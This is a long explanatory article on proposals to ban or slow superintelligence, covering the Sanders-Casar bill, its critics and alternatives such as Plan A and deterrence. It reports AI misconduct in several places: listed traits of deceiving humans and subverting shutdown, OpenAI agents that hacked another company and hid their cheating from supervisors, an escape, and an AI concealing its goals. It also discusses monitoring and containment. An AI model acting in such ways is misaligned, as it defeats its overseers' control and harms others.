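- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sponsors' September announcement gave subverting shutdown commands as another example of a dangerous ability.

The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that shows even one of the listed traits. The ban would also cover systems used only inside a company, such as a model that a laboratory reserves for its own researchers.

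*A Narrow Path* would also stop AI from speeding up AI research, but by restricting how people use a system. The insurance company in the earlier example could still use a coding model on its billing software. The Sanders-Casar rule is instead based on what a system can do. If the coding model could automate AI research, the insurer would be breaking the law by keeping a copy on its own computers, even if it used the model only for billing software.

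Some of the traits listed in the bill have little to do with superintelligence. Automated AI research is the route to superintelligence that most supporters of a ban worry about, but a model could help a chemist make a nerve agent without being any closer to outperforming people at everything else. A poker program deceives people whenever it bluffs. A court might decide that bluffing could not "lead to" superintelligence, but it would have to read that phrase as a limit on the listed traits.

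### The pause and the new department

The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more, the level at which ControlAI would require a training licence. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about possible medical breakthroughs. Some of that work could continue well below the threshold, since AlphaFold took less than a thousandth as much compute.

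Stan reports that the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. The pause has no fixed end date. Congress would have to fund the department, and officials would have to staff it and write the rules, so a slow or unwilling administration could prolong the pause just by leaving posts empty.

After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their development and use, with advice from a board of outside experts. It would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Destroying one could be difficult, because the department would have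 to find every copy of its weights.

This part of the bill is a licensing system, much like the ones Aguirre and ControlAI propose. A company with a charter could build advanced AI, but no charter would allow it to build superintelligence.

### Prison, dissolution and foreign policy

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years. Sanders and Casar compare these terms to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning the government would force it to dissolve.

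Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness generally means going ahead despite knowing of a serious risk, so the bill could cover some accidents that ControlAI's phrase "deliberate" development would not. For example, an executive who approved a large training run, knowing that the model might become good at hacking, could be reckless even if nobody wanted that ability.

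The bill would also make it United States policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, coordinate with allies and use export controls. The new department would work with the State Department on these efforts. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory pause at home without an international agreement. Aguirre's plan would let the United States lift its pause if other countries refused to join, but this bill would require American companies to stop even if the negotiations failed.

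### Whether it would outlaw today's AI

Reason argues that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would ban AI that leading laboratories are already developing. In their press release of 23 September, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on their list of forbidden traits.

Reason also cites an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. People could dispute whether doubling the pace "greatly" accelerates research, but Reason argues that a system that automates research has the trait anyway, because "greatly" applies only to acceleration.

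The laboratories could partly defend themselves by arguing that to "automate" AI research could mean doing all of it, and that people still direct the work. A court that accepted this reading might allow a model that writes most of a laboratory's code, though the sponsors' remark about today's models would make the argument harder to win.

It would be harder to argue that a current general model lacks the other traits. OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July and, according to Axios, tried to hide their cheating while telling each other that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. On a plain reading, that is both hacking and deceiving humans. The traits apply to models of any size, so the 10²⁵ threshold would not exempt such a model. Reason is therefore right that the precursor rule would make some of today's leading models illegal to develop, own or run.

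A leading general model can already match professionals at much of programming, mathematics and translation. A prosecutor could make a reasonable case that such a model is a superintelligence under the summary's "match" and "broad range", especially by adding that the model is easy to modify. The introduced bill would require proof that the model beats people in most domains. The developer could point to jobs that people learn over months of practice, and the result would depend on which tasks the court counted. The second test would probably not cover today's models, since none is known to be capable of disempowering humanity.

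The closest thing to a reply from the sponsors is Casar's assurance, given two months before Reason's article, that the bill would not pause all AI. It doesn't answer the objection to the permanent ban on precursor traits. A better answer might be that developers could repair their models by removing dangerous abilities under the department's supervision. But a developer would still possess an illegal system until the repair was finished, and perhaps nobody knows how to remove the ability to deceive without making the model useless.

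Sanders may not want to withdraw any existing models. In a call with reporters, he said it was irresponsible to let companies that are losing control make their products "even more advanced". The pause alone would stop that, at least for the largest models.

### Supporters, critics and prospects

Several employees of AI companies have endorsed the bill. Fortune's *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an Associated Press report, names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Cerón Uribe said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. Scholz, who was not speaking for his employer, said existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the present course. He supported a ban "for the foreseeable future", whereas the bill's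 ban would be permanent.

Some people who want strict regulation oppose the bill or have declined to back it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he could accept a pause lasting several years. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) says a permanent, unilateral ban is too broad and would guarantee that the United States falls behind. He also thought that the sponsors were naive about how hard it is to measure AI's abilities, and that authoritarians could exploit the rules. He wrote this on the day the bill was announced, before the full text was out.

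Marcus suggested borrowing Aguirre's language, which would let a developer build a more capable system after convincing an independent authority that it was safe enough. He argued that this would give companies a standard to aim for. The bill's charters would do something similar for advanced AI, but a company that could prove its superintelligence safe would still have to ask Congress to change the law.

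Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the issue seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He had earlier called for an enforceable deal between the American and Chinese presidents.

The Associated Press judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. President Donald Trump opposed the idea. He told the UN General Assembly that week that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and repeated his opposition to what he calls a globalist scheme to control AI. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless both chambers pass it first.

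The ban may matter more as a position for candidates than as a bill. Progressives in Congress see it as a top priority for Democrats who might run for president in 2028, according to Wu (2026), in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*. Sanders may find some allies on the right. He and Steve Bannon both oppose new data centres, and they attended the same AI conference in September.

### Casar's narrower ban

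In early November, Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). He then told the podcast Machine Gods that a "skinny bill" on RSI alone would be an important priority in the next Congress and might attract Republican support. He wanted to hold RSI back until there was "better control on the situation", which sounds more like an open-ended pause than the permanent ban in the September bill.

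A skinny bill could leave out the new department and the rules on weapons and deception, which would give opponents less to object to. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement. When the podcast's host asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the September bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and, as Reason notes, never defines it. The closest it comes is the first precursor trait, which covers automating or greatly accelerating AI research. If Casar reused that wording, the skinny bill would still apply to the coding models that AI laboratories use every day.

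## The case that a ban would do more harm than good

On the day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". ITIF (2026) argued that more capable systems could speed up medicine and research and lower costs for American families. Other opponents worry more about the powers governments would need to enforce a ban, or doubt that anyone could yet write a sensible one.

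### Dean Ball's position

Dean Ball, who debated Max Tegmark about the 2025 statement, makes most of these objections. In a 2025 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, he said some form of superintelligence was very likely within 20 years. He also considered AI-assisted bioweapons research a real threat. He still opposed most AI regulation because he thinks government in a democracy is, as Wiblin quotes him, "sort of meant to be reactive". He called the 2025 statement "counterproductive and silly". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and described the statement as a "Stop AI" letter.

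Ball now has a commercial interest in the question. He joined OpenAI to lead a team working on its AI policy and internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). He made his case against a ban before taking the job.

Ball does not oppose every slowdown. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if it became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. Ball also signed the request. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Ball as saying he had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a pace "still much faster than even today's rate". Ball expects things to go extremely well if people exercise "moderate prudence".

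### Lives lost to delay

The argument from lost benefits has three premises:

1. If superintelligence went well, it would cure diseases, slow ageing and make people much richer.
2. Until somebody builds it, people will go on dying of things it could have prevented.
3. A ban would not reduce the danger enough to make up for those deaths.

Governments should therefore let developers go ahead.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the dangers widely known, quantifies this trade-off in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026). He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have a risky operation. Refusing is also dangerous, since about 170,000 people already die every day. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of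 a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the only choice is between building it now and never, building it raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

That figure depends on a very large gain in lifespan. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

Most proposed bans would end eventually, so a ten-year delay is a fairer test. This example assumes that superintelligence is ready today and that ten years of safety research would halve the risk of it going badly. If it goes well, everyone alive at the time gets the same long life, and if it goes badly, everyone dies. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million of the world's 8.3 billion people would die during a ten-year ban.

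This comparison assumes that a ten-year ban would halve the risk of superintelligence killing everyone. If the risk today is 20%, building now leaves an average of 6.64 billion survivors (80% of 8.3 billion). Waiting leaves 6.91 billion (90% of the 7.68 billion still alive after ten years), so the ban is better by about 270 million lives on average. If the risk today is 10%, building now is better by about 170 million. The two choices are equal when today's risk is about 14%.

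This calculation counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent all future lives, while a ten-year delay would prevent few of them. To include future people, let N be the number of people alive, D the number who die during the ban, F the weight given to future people and c the share of the extinction risk that the ban removes. The ban is worthwhile if today's extinction risk is greater than D ÷ (c(N + F) + (1 − c)D).

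| Weight given to all future people | Break-even risk if the ban halves the danger | Break-even risk if the ban removes a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14% | 45% |
| Ten times everyone alive today | 1.4% | 6.4% |
| A hundred times everyone alive today | 0.15% | 0.7% |

All the figures in the table lie between Ball's estimate of 0.01% and Tegmark's estimate of over 90%. At Ball's level of risk, someone would have to give future people about 1,500 times the weight of everyone now living to favour even a ban that halved the danger. The MIRI researchers consider a 10% risk reason enough to stop. That risk does not justify a ten-year ban for the sake of people alive today, but it does if future people count for ten times as much.

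The figures in the table are for a ban that ends on time. The post *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, November 2026) argues that a pause would probably cause an AI winter, a long collapse in funding. Investors would leave, and it would be hard to get them back. If the ban lasted 30 years and still only halved the risk, the break-even point for people alive today would rise from 14% to about 37%.

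The case for a ban also depends on safety researchers making good use of the extra time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, distinguishes the ability to restrain AI development from the ability to make it safer. In his terms, a ban provides only restraint. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest in the first weeks and months after an AGI exists, because researchers could then test the real system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before putting it into wide use. If he is right, the ten years of an early ban would come when research is slower.

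Supporters of a ban reply that people do not have to wait for superintelligence to get better medicine. Tegmark would rather use controllable tools for now and have a safe superintelligence in 20 years than a rushed one in three. Part of Bostrom's paper supports him. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence if ordinary medicine or more limited AI were about to cut the rate of age-related decline by 90%, since most people would live to see it arrive.

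The evidence of benefits so far doesn't settle how much people would lose from a ban. AlphaFold has helped biologists, and every major proposal would allow a system like it. Strict proposals would stop developers from improving general-purpose models or outlaw some of them. Those models have proved open conjectures in mathematics, but the proofs don't cure disease. Bostrom himself expects AI that falls just short of AGI to lower death rates slowly, because new treatments have to go through clinical trials. A drug designed by a superintelligence might have to go through them too, and nobody has shown that a superintelligence could give people 1,400 years of life.

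Bostrom expects older people to favour an earlier launch of superintelligence because they have less time to wait. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he turns 65. He calls Bostrom's case for moving fast "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

Bostrom cautions in the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that his calculation leaves out other important factors, and he notes that his earlier work found that very long delays could be best if future people count. His argument is strong against never building superintelligence but much weaker against a ban of a few years, unless the risk is low or the research achieves little.

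### Who would control the computers

Ball's worst fear about AI is tyranny, which worries him more than losing a race to China. He can imagine something like the Middle Ages, with a few people controlling the means of violence, a middle class living off legal privileges and a large underclass with little say in its own life. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this more likely. Applied to a ban, his argument goes like this:

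1. Nobody can find out whether superintelligence is safe without building at least large parts of it.
2. A ban that ends on proof of safety would therefore have to let some approved group build it.
3. That group would have a monopoly, perhaps as "a global governmental cartel".
4. The people in charge of the monopoly could use it to dominate everyone else.

A ban meant to keep humanity in control might then leave a few officials in control of humanity.

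Tegmark disputes the first premise by pointing to nuclear reactors. As he describes the law, a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. But physicists understand reactors well enough to do that calculation, whereas nobody can do one for a large neural network. Ball compares AI with aircraft, which regulators approve partly by checking components such as turbine blades against known standards. He doubts that anyone could write equivalent standards for a system that can do almost anything.

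Ball is probably right that, with today's methods, developers would have to build a superintelligence to learn whether it is safe. Supporters can accept that premise and still want a ban, since having to build something to learn whether it kills everyone is a good reason not to build it. They would then have to explain how the ban could ever end.

The second premise fits some plans better than others. *A Narrow Path* includes GUARD, a joint laboratory of the kind Ball describes, though its first task would not be to build superintelligence. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues has no such laboratory, so nobody would hold the monopoly while its restrictions lasted. But even without superintelligence, a government could abuse the treaty's powers over data centres and research. Aguirre suggests dividing control of the chips among several governments, which would protect people from one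 bad government but not from several acting together.

The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, gives a more general reply. He argues that liberal societies began when people deferred to a higher power to stop them from killing each other. He adds that power could become concentrated very quickly anyway if AI companies let their systems improve without coordination. Hammond was defending the ability to slow AI down, not a ban, but supporters of a ban can make the same point. Mowshowitz asks what would keep a free society going if AI outperformed people at everything and one company was far ahead of the rest.

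Ball answers that he doesn't expect that kind of AI, so he thinks a ban would create a real danger, the new powers, to avoid an unlikely one. People who do expect it have to compare two concentrations of power. A ban would concentrate power immediately, but courts and legislatures could still limit it. That power would have to extend to smaller machines as the technology improved, so Ball's objection gets stronger the longer a ban lasts.

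### Leaving the lead to the careless

An article opposing the 2025 statement, Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence*, adapts an old slogan: "if ASI is outlawed, only outlaws will develop it". (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) The reasoning is:

1. Careful companies and law-abiding countries would obey a ban.
2. Others would ignore it or work in secret.
3. The first superintelligence would therefore come from people who take less care, or who mean harm.

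On this view, everyone is safer if the careful developers stay ahead. Mindplex adds that only a good superintelligence could protect people from a bad one, as antivirus software protects a computer.

Ball makes a milder version of the argument. He considers AI a national security priority and thinks the United States would face "a really big cost" if it slowed down while others did not. Marcus objects to the Sanders-Casar bill partly for this reason.

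Whether a ban backfires depends on how likely a careless developer is to succeed despite it. Suppose a careful company would otherwise reach superintelligence first, with a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that superintelligence built by a careless rival would have a 30% chance of doing so. If a ban stops the careful company and the rival is certain to succeed, the risk triples. If the ban also makes it harder for the rival to get chips and staff, reducing its chance of success to one in five, the overall risk falls to 6%. With these numbers, the ban makes people safer if the rival's chance of success is below one in three.

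Tegmark questions whether the lead is worth having. He distinguishes between two races. The first is for economic and military dominance, which he thinks countries can win with AI tools they control. The second is to be first to release a superintelligence that nobody can control. He calls this a "suicide race" because the winner would lose power along with everyone else. He expects China's leaders to avoid the second race to protect their own rule, though he doesn't speak for them.

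His reply also weakens the antivirus comparison, because a good superintelligence could protect people only if its builders knew how to make it good. If scientists agreed that the builders knew how, the 2025 statement's first condition for lifting the ban would nearly be met.

The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further and says AI companies are not in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if both stopped. He argues that the technology is now so dangerous that a company should stop even if its rivals don't, and that stopping would make it easier for them to follow. He accepts that this depends on how dangerous the situation is. In August, Mowshowitz, who generally wants more caution, did not think it was that dangerous yet, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

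The objection to unilateral restraint applies most strongly to the Sanders-Casar bill, which does not depend on other countries agreeing. It is weaker against the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, which includes measures against countries that stay out. A national law would at least stop a careful American company from losing ground to a careless American one. Some company leaders seem to want this protection. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the leading companies to slow down together, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly backed him. *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) reports that the White House pushed back.

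### Rules written too early

Ball told 80,000 Hours, the careers organisation that produces Wiblin's podcast, that his big concern was locking in something worse than people could have had. His argument has four premises:

1. Nobody knows what form superintelligence will take, or which of its features would make it dangerous.
2. A law has to describe what it forbids in advance.
3. The description will probably cover useful systems and may miss dangerous ones.
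4. Once people's jobs and businesses depend on a rule, it is hard to change.

He concludes that governments should learn from experience first, then turn the standards that work into law.

In the debate, when GPT-5 was the newest model, Ball imagined lawmakers deciding in advance that GPT-7 would be too frightening to allow. Yet GPT-7 might be the brilliant but harmless system he expected by about 2030. The broad definition in Sanders and Casar's summary partly supports his point.

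Ball's main example of lock-in is the US Food and Drug Administration. Its trials measure average results across large groups, which made sense when doctors thought a disease was much the same in every patient. Researchers now know that one person's cancer can be very different from another's, and that many patients need treatments designed for them. The trials do not suit such treatments, but the businesses that run the trials have an interest in keeping the system. Ball still wants companies to test drugs before giving them to people. He thinks an AI regulator would lock in similar mistakes, in a technology that is changing much faster.

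Ball also expects a regulator to consider more than the risk of extinction. He would not worry about the results if the Supreme Court voted on every new model and considered only whether it was likely to take over the world, though he still would not support the law. But a real board might include union representatives and reject a safe model because it threatened jobs. The 2025 statement is open to this objection because its second condition lets the public refuse a superintelligence for any reason, even if it is controllable.

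Ball would rather regulate the places where AI could do harm. Health inspectors check the restaurant that sells a sandwich, he says, but not the computers it uses to order the ham. To prevent an AI-designed pandemic, he would require companies that make DNA to check whether an order could be part of a dangerous pathogen, a policy he worked on in the White House. That could stop a terrorist who uses a chatbot, but it would do much less against a superintelligence that could find a way around the check.

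Tegmark replies that governments already restrict some research before anyone gets hurt. Scientists who want to make a virus more dangerous need approval and a secure laboratory, and he considers recursive self-improvement the digital equivalent. Ball answers that people have always used iron to make better iron and computers to make better computers, without any runaway process. Tegmark responds that people were involved at every step and limited the speed. Hammond expects that without people involved, an improvement that used to take three to six months might take a day. If this forecast is even roughly right, a government that waits for experience will have very little time to act on it.

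Ball accepts that the largest risks call for policies other than lawsuits, so he and Tegmark disagree mainly about when to act. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, says governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot after the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked another company. A month after the hack, Hammond pointed out that no American law explicitly prohibited a company from letting AI improve itself indefinitely and releasing the result.

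Ball's argument is a good reason to prefer rules that officials can revise, such as Aguirre's adjustable compute caps, over a permanent ban that only Congress can change. But people can learn from experience only if they survive the first serious mistake, and Ball's confidence that they would rests largely on his 0.01% risk estimate.

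## The case for slowing, deterring or adapting instead of banning

Many people don't want a ban even though they take the danger of superintelligence more seriously than Dean Ball does. Some would let developers approach superintelligence slowly, under an agreement between the United States and China. Others expect governments to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Some researchers doubt that superintelligence is a coherent goal and would rather make society better at withstanding harm from AI.

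### A planned slowdown to 2040

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen helped write *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026, they and four co-authors published what they want governments to do instead. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents this "Plan A" as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040:

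- **From 2029:** The United States and China declare where their AI chips are and halt new training runs while they negotiate.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies resume training in inspected data centres. The two governments set a ceiling on AI's abilities and raise it together.
- **Mid-2030s:** AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and the governments hold it there. Vast numbers of these systems work on alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that people would want it to have.
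- **2040:** Developers build superintelligence if they have solved alignment. If they haven't, the pause continues.

Life would still change very quickly. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo discusses a world where only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037 and the government pays everyone a dividend from AI's output. In Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), that dividend starts at $25,000 a year per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035.

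Inspectors would track AI chips, as under the MIRI treaty, and use sales records to trace old ones. Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports that the authors expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. If one secret project had the other 1.5%, the open projects would have about 66 times as much computing power. The authors calculate that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement.

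Companies would have to publish their research, including how they train their models. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look*, that he wanted transparency about "everything but the model weights". The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would instead make it illegal to publish some of the same research. Kokotajlo thinks openness would help outsiders spot dangerous practices and let more companies catch up, so that no single company had a monopoly. But openness would also give any secret project the latest methods.

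*Plan A* also includes precautions in case the agreement fails. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival power could easily seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its machines abroad to stop the other from capturing them. Kyle Corbitt, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, can't see Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres on those terms. Mowshowitz does not consider this an especially hard part of the plan, as long as the economics work.

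### Why its authors would not simply stop

Plan A would itself ban rapid AI improvement driven by automated AI research. But it would let companies train general-purpose AI up to the level of top experts and use it to study AI, which both *A Narrow Path* and the MIRI treaty aim to prevent.

Its authors call a complete halt "Plan S". They sympathize with it but expect it to collapse. Alexander points out that the START treaties on nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. During a halt, chips and algorithms would keep improving, and a secret project would have more time to succeed.

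Suppose an agreement collapses after eight years. Under a complete halt, safety researchers would have spent those years studying today's models, whereas under Plan A they would have studied much more capable systems and had those systems' help. But rivals would also start from more capable systems under Plan A. Plan A is therefore better than a ban only if the agreement is likely to fail and expert-level AI is controllable and useful for safety research. Its authors largely accept this. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes their advice to prefer a halt if the agreement looks stable and more capable AI would add little to safety.

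To control the systems, they would keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights out would take decades. AI from other companies and countries would monitor everything the systems did and report anything suspicious to people. The authors don't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence.

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he still prefers a halt. He expects people who work on alignment with AI's help to settle on wrong answers, and to carry on even if they should back off. He thinks Plan A's best chance is to produce evidence that persuades world leaders to stop completely.

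Another worry is the growing supply of chips. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, notes that the world's computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement broke down and the new data centres survived, AI could improve itself much faster than it could have without the agreement. A ban that also restricted chip production would leave less computing power for anyone who broke it.

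Another critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, argues that the plan has no real decision procedures. It is unclear what would happen if American officials thought it was safe to raise the ceiling and Chinese officials disagreed.

Plan A puts the chance that governments adopt something like it at 5% to 20%. Even if they do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". That is above the 10% risk at which the MIRI researchers would stop, so Plan A would probably be too dangerous for them, but Kokotajlo thinks the alternatives are worse.

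### The companies' slowdown and the lawsuit

AI companies could also slow down without waiting for a treaty. But a company that slowed down alone would fall behind its competitors, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic ended a June 2026 essay on recursive self-improvement by calling for a slowdown, and warns that antitrust law might prevent the companies from agreeing to one.

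In July, AI company employees asked for tools to slow development, and OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the request. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, the signatories wanted a way to slow down together, with checks, if AI began to automate AI research.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but was much less certain how far this would speed up AI development or how dangerous it would be. It still recommended some preparation, partly because a public backlash might otherwise lead to badly reasoned policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

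Dario Amodei called for a joint slowdown in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Amodei asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", so the companies could hold them without breaking antitrust law. Altman replied that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption.

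Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies (ABC News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which makes the subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their evidence comes from the companies' public statements.

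The Sherman Act forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". According to the legal publication Lawfare, courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal regardless of any benefits. For most others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause is a hard case, and safety may be a weak defence even under the second test, because in 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

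A law requiring a slowdown would largely avoid this problem, since companies that obeyed it would not be making a private deal. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs do not object to companies asking the government for regulation. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies were left to decide safety matters among themselves.

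Supporters of a ban can use the same argument. A voluntary slowdown would let each company keep working towards superintelligence, and the companies would decide when to speed up again. It could replace a ban only if the companies kept their promises and no competitor outside the group overtook them. Aguirre wants Anthropic to push for a binding law, which would not rely on promises.

### Deterrence by sabotage

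Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, don't expect voluntary pauses to end the race between states. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the AI company Scale AI. They expect fear of sabotage to restrain governments:

1. If a state lost control of a superintelligence, it would endanger every other state.
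2. If the state kept control, it could use the superintelligence to dominate the others.
3. Rival states would therefore want to stop the project whether or not they expected it to work.
4. They could do so fairly easily, by disrupting training with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bombing data centres.
5. Knowing this, no state would try to seize dominance through AI.

In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can be deterred from seeking dominance through AI by the threat that rivals will sabotage their projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. Their strategy also includes keeping AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and making more chips domestically.

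MAIM would set no legal limit on training. A government could use increasingly capable AI in its economy and armed forces, including models far above any proposed compute cap, as long as its rivals did not think it was trying to dominate them. MAIM also has a practical advantage over a treaty because no government has to sign it.

The main objection is that sabotage may come too late. The threat of nuclear retaliation is credible because a country could still carry it out after being attacked. Sabotage works only before the rival succeeds, so a government has to notice the project, recognise it as a bid for dominance and act in time. Even OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice its own agents' escape in July, and a foreign intelligence service would usually know less than the company. Kokotajlo and his co-authors forecast that, without a slowdown, AI would go from outperforming top experts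 to superintelligence in only two months.

A government could also attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, perhaps starting a war. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce this danger by explaining in advance how they would respond to each kind of provocation, building data centres far from cities, and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them.

These measures would help, but they would also make deterrence more like a treaty. If rivals can inspect each other's data centres, they may also be able to check compliance with a compute limit. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues also allows attacks, but states would at least know from its written compute limit what could provoke one. Deterrence is the better choice if governments can monitor each other well enough to make credible threats but do not trust each other enough to agree on limits.

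Plan A uses a threat similar to MAIM's, but mainly against data centres built after the agreement and outside both countries. Destroying those would probably be less likely to start a war than bombing a rival's territory, but Plan A, unlike MAIM, depends on an agreement.

### Treating AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton University, think the whole discussion is based on a mistaken view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI to change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades. They doubt that superintelligence is a coherent goal, partly because they do not think a single scale can measure intelligence.

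Their forecast rests on the claim that putting a technology to use takes longer than inventing it. A company can release a better model every few months, but a hospital has to test the model, retrain staff and satisfy regulators before changing how it treats patients. Factory owners took decades to gain much from electricity because they first had to reorganise their factories around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also care more about how much power people give an AI system than about how intelligent it is. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with something important. They expect people to control more capable systems with audits, monitoring and strict limits on access.

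They would strengthen society's defences instead of restricting who can build AI. When someone asks a model for a marketing email, it is hard to detect whether they will use it for fraud, but an email provider can block suspicious messages and a bank can check unusual payments. They oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, because a failure at one company could then affect everyone. Their approach would permit nearly all the research and training that a ban would stop, as well as the release of powerful models for anyone to download.

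Adaptation is better than a ban if AI becomes dangerous slowly and its early failures are small and easy to see. Ban supporters have good reasons to doubt both conditions. AI companies can use their models in their own research before hospitals or banks adopt them. Kokotajlo would have preferred the companies to automate other jobs first and AI research last. The July hack by OpenAI's agents happened during a safety exercise, so slow adoption by customers would not have prevented it.

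The paperclip robot is also a convenient example because its faults are obvious. Kokotajlo worries about an AI that knows its goals differ from its makers' and hides this until it no longer needs to. After seeing years of good behaviour, its owner might give it more power.

Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, favours something close to adaptation. He argues that societies should keep learning by trial and error, with precautions for a few risks such as biological weapons, and he compares Plan A to central planning. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* replies that the plan would allow ten more years of trial and error, while a race would leave a few months at most, but this answers his complaint only if superintelligence is close.

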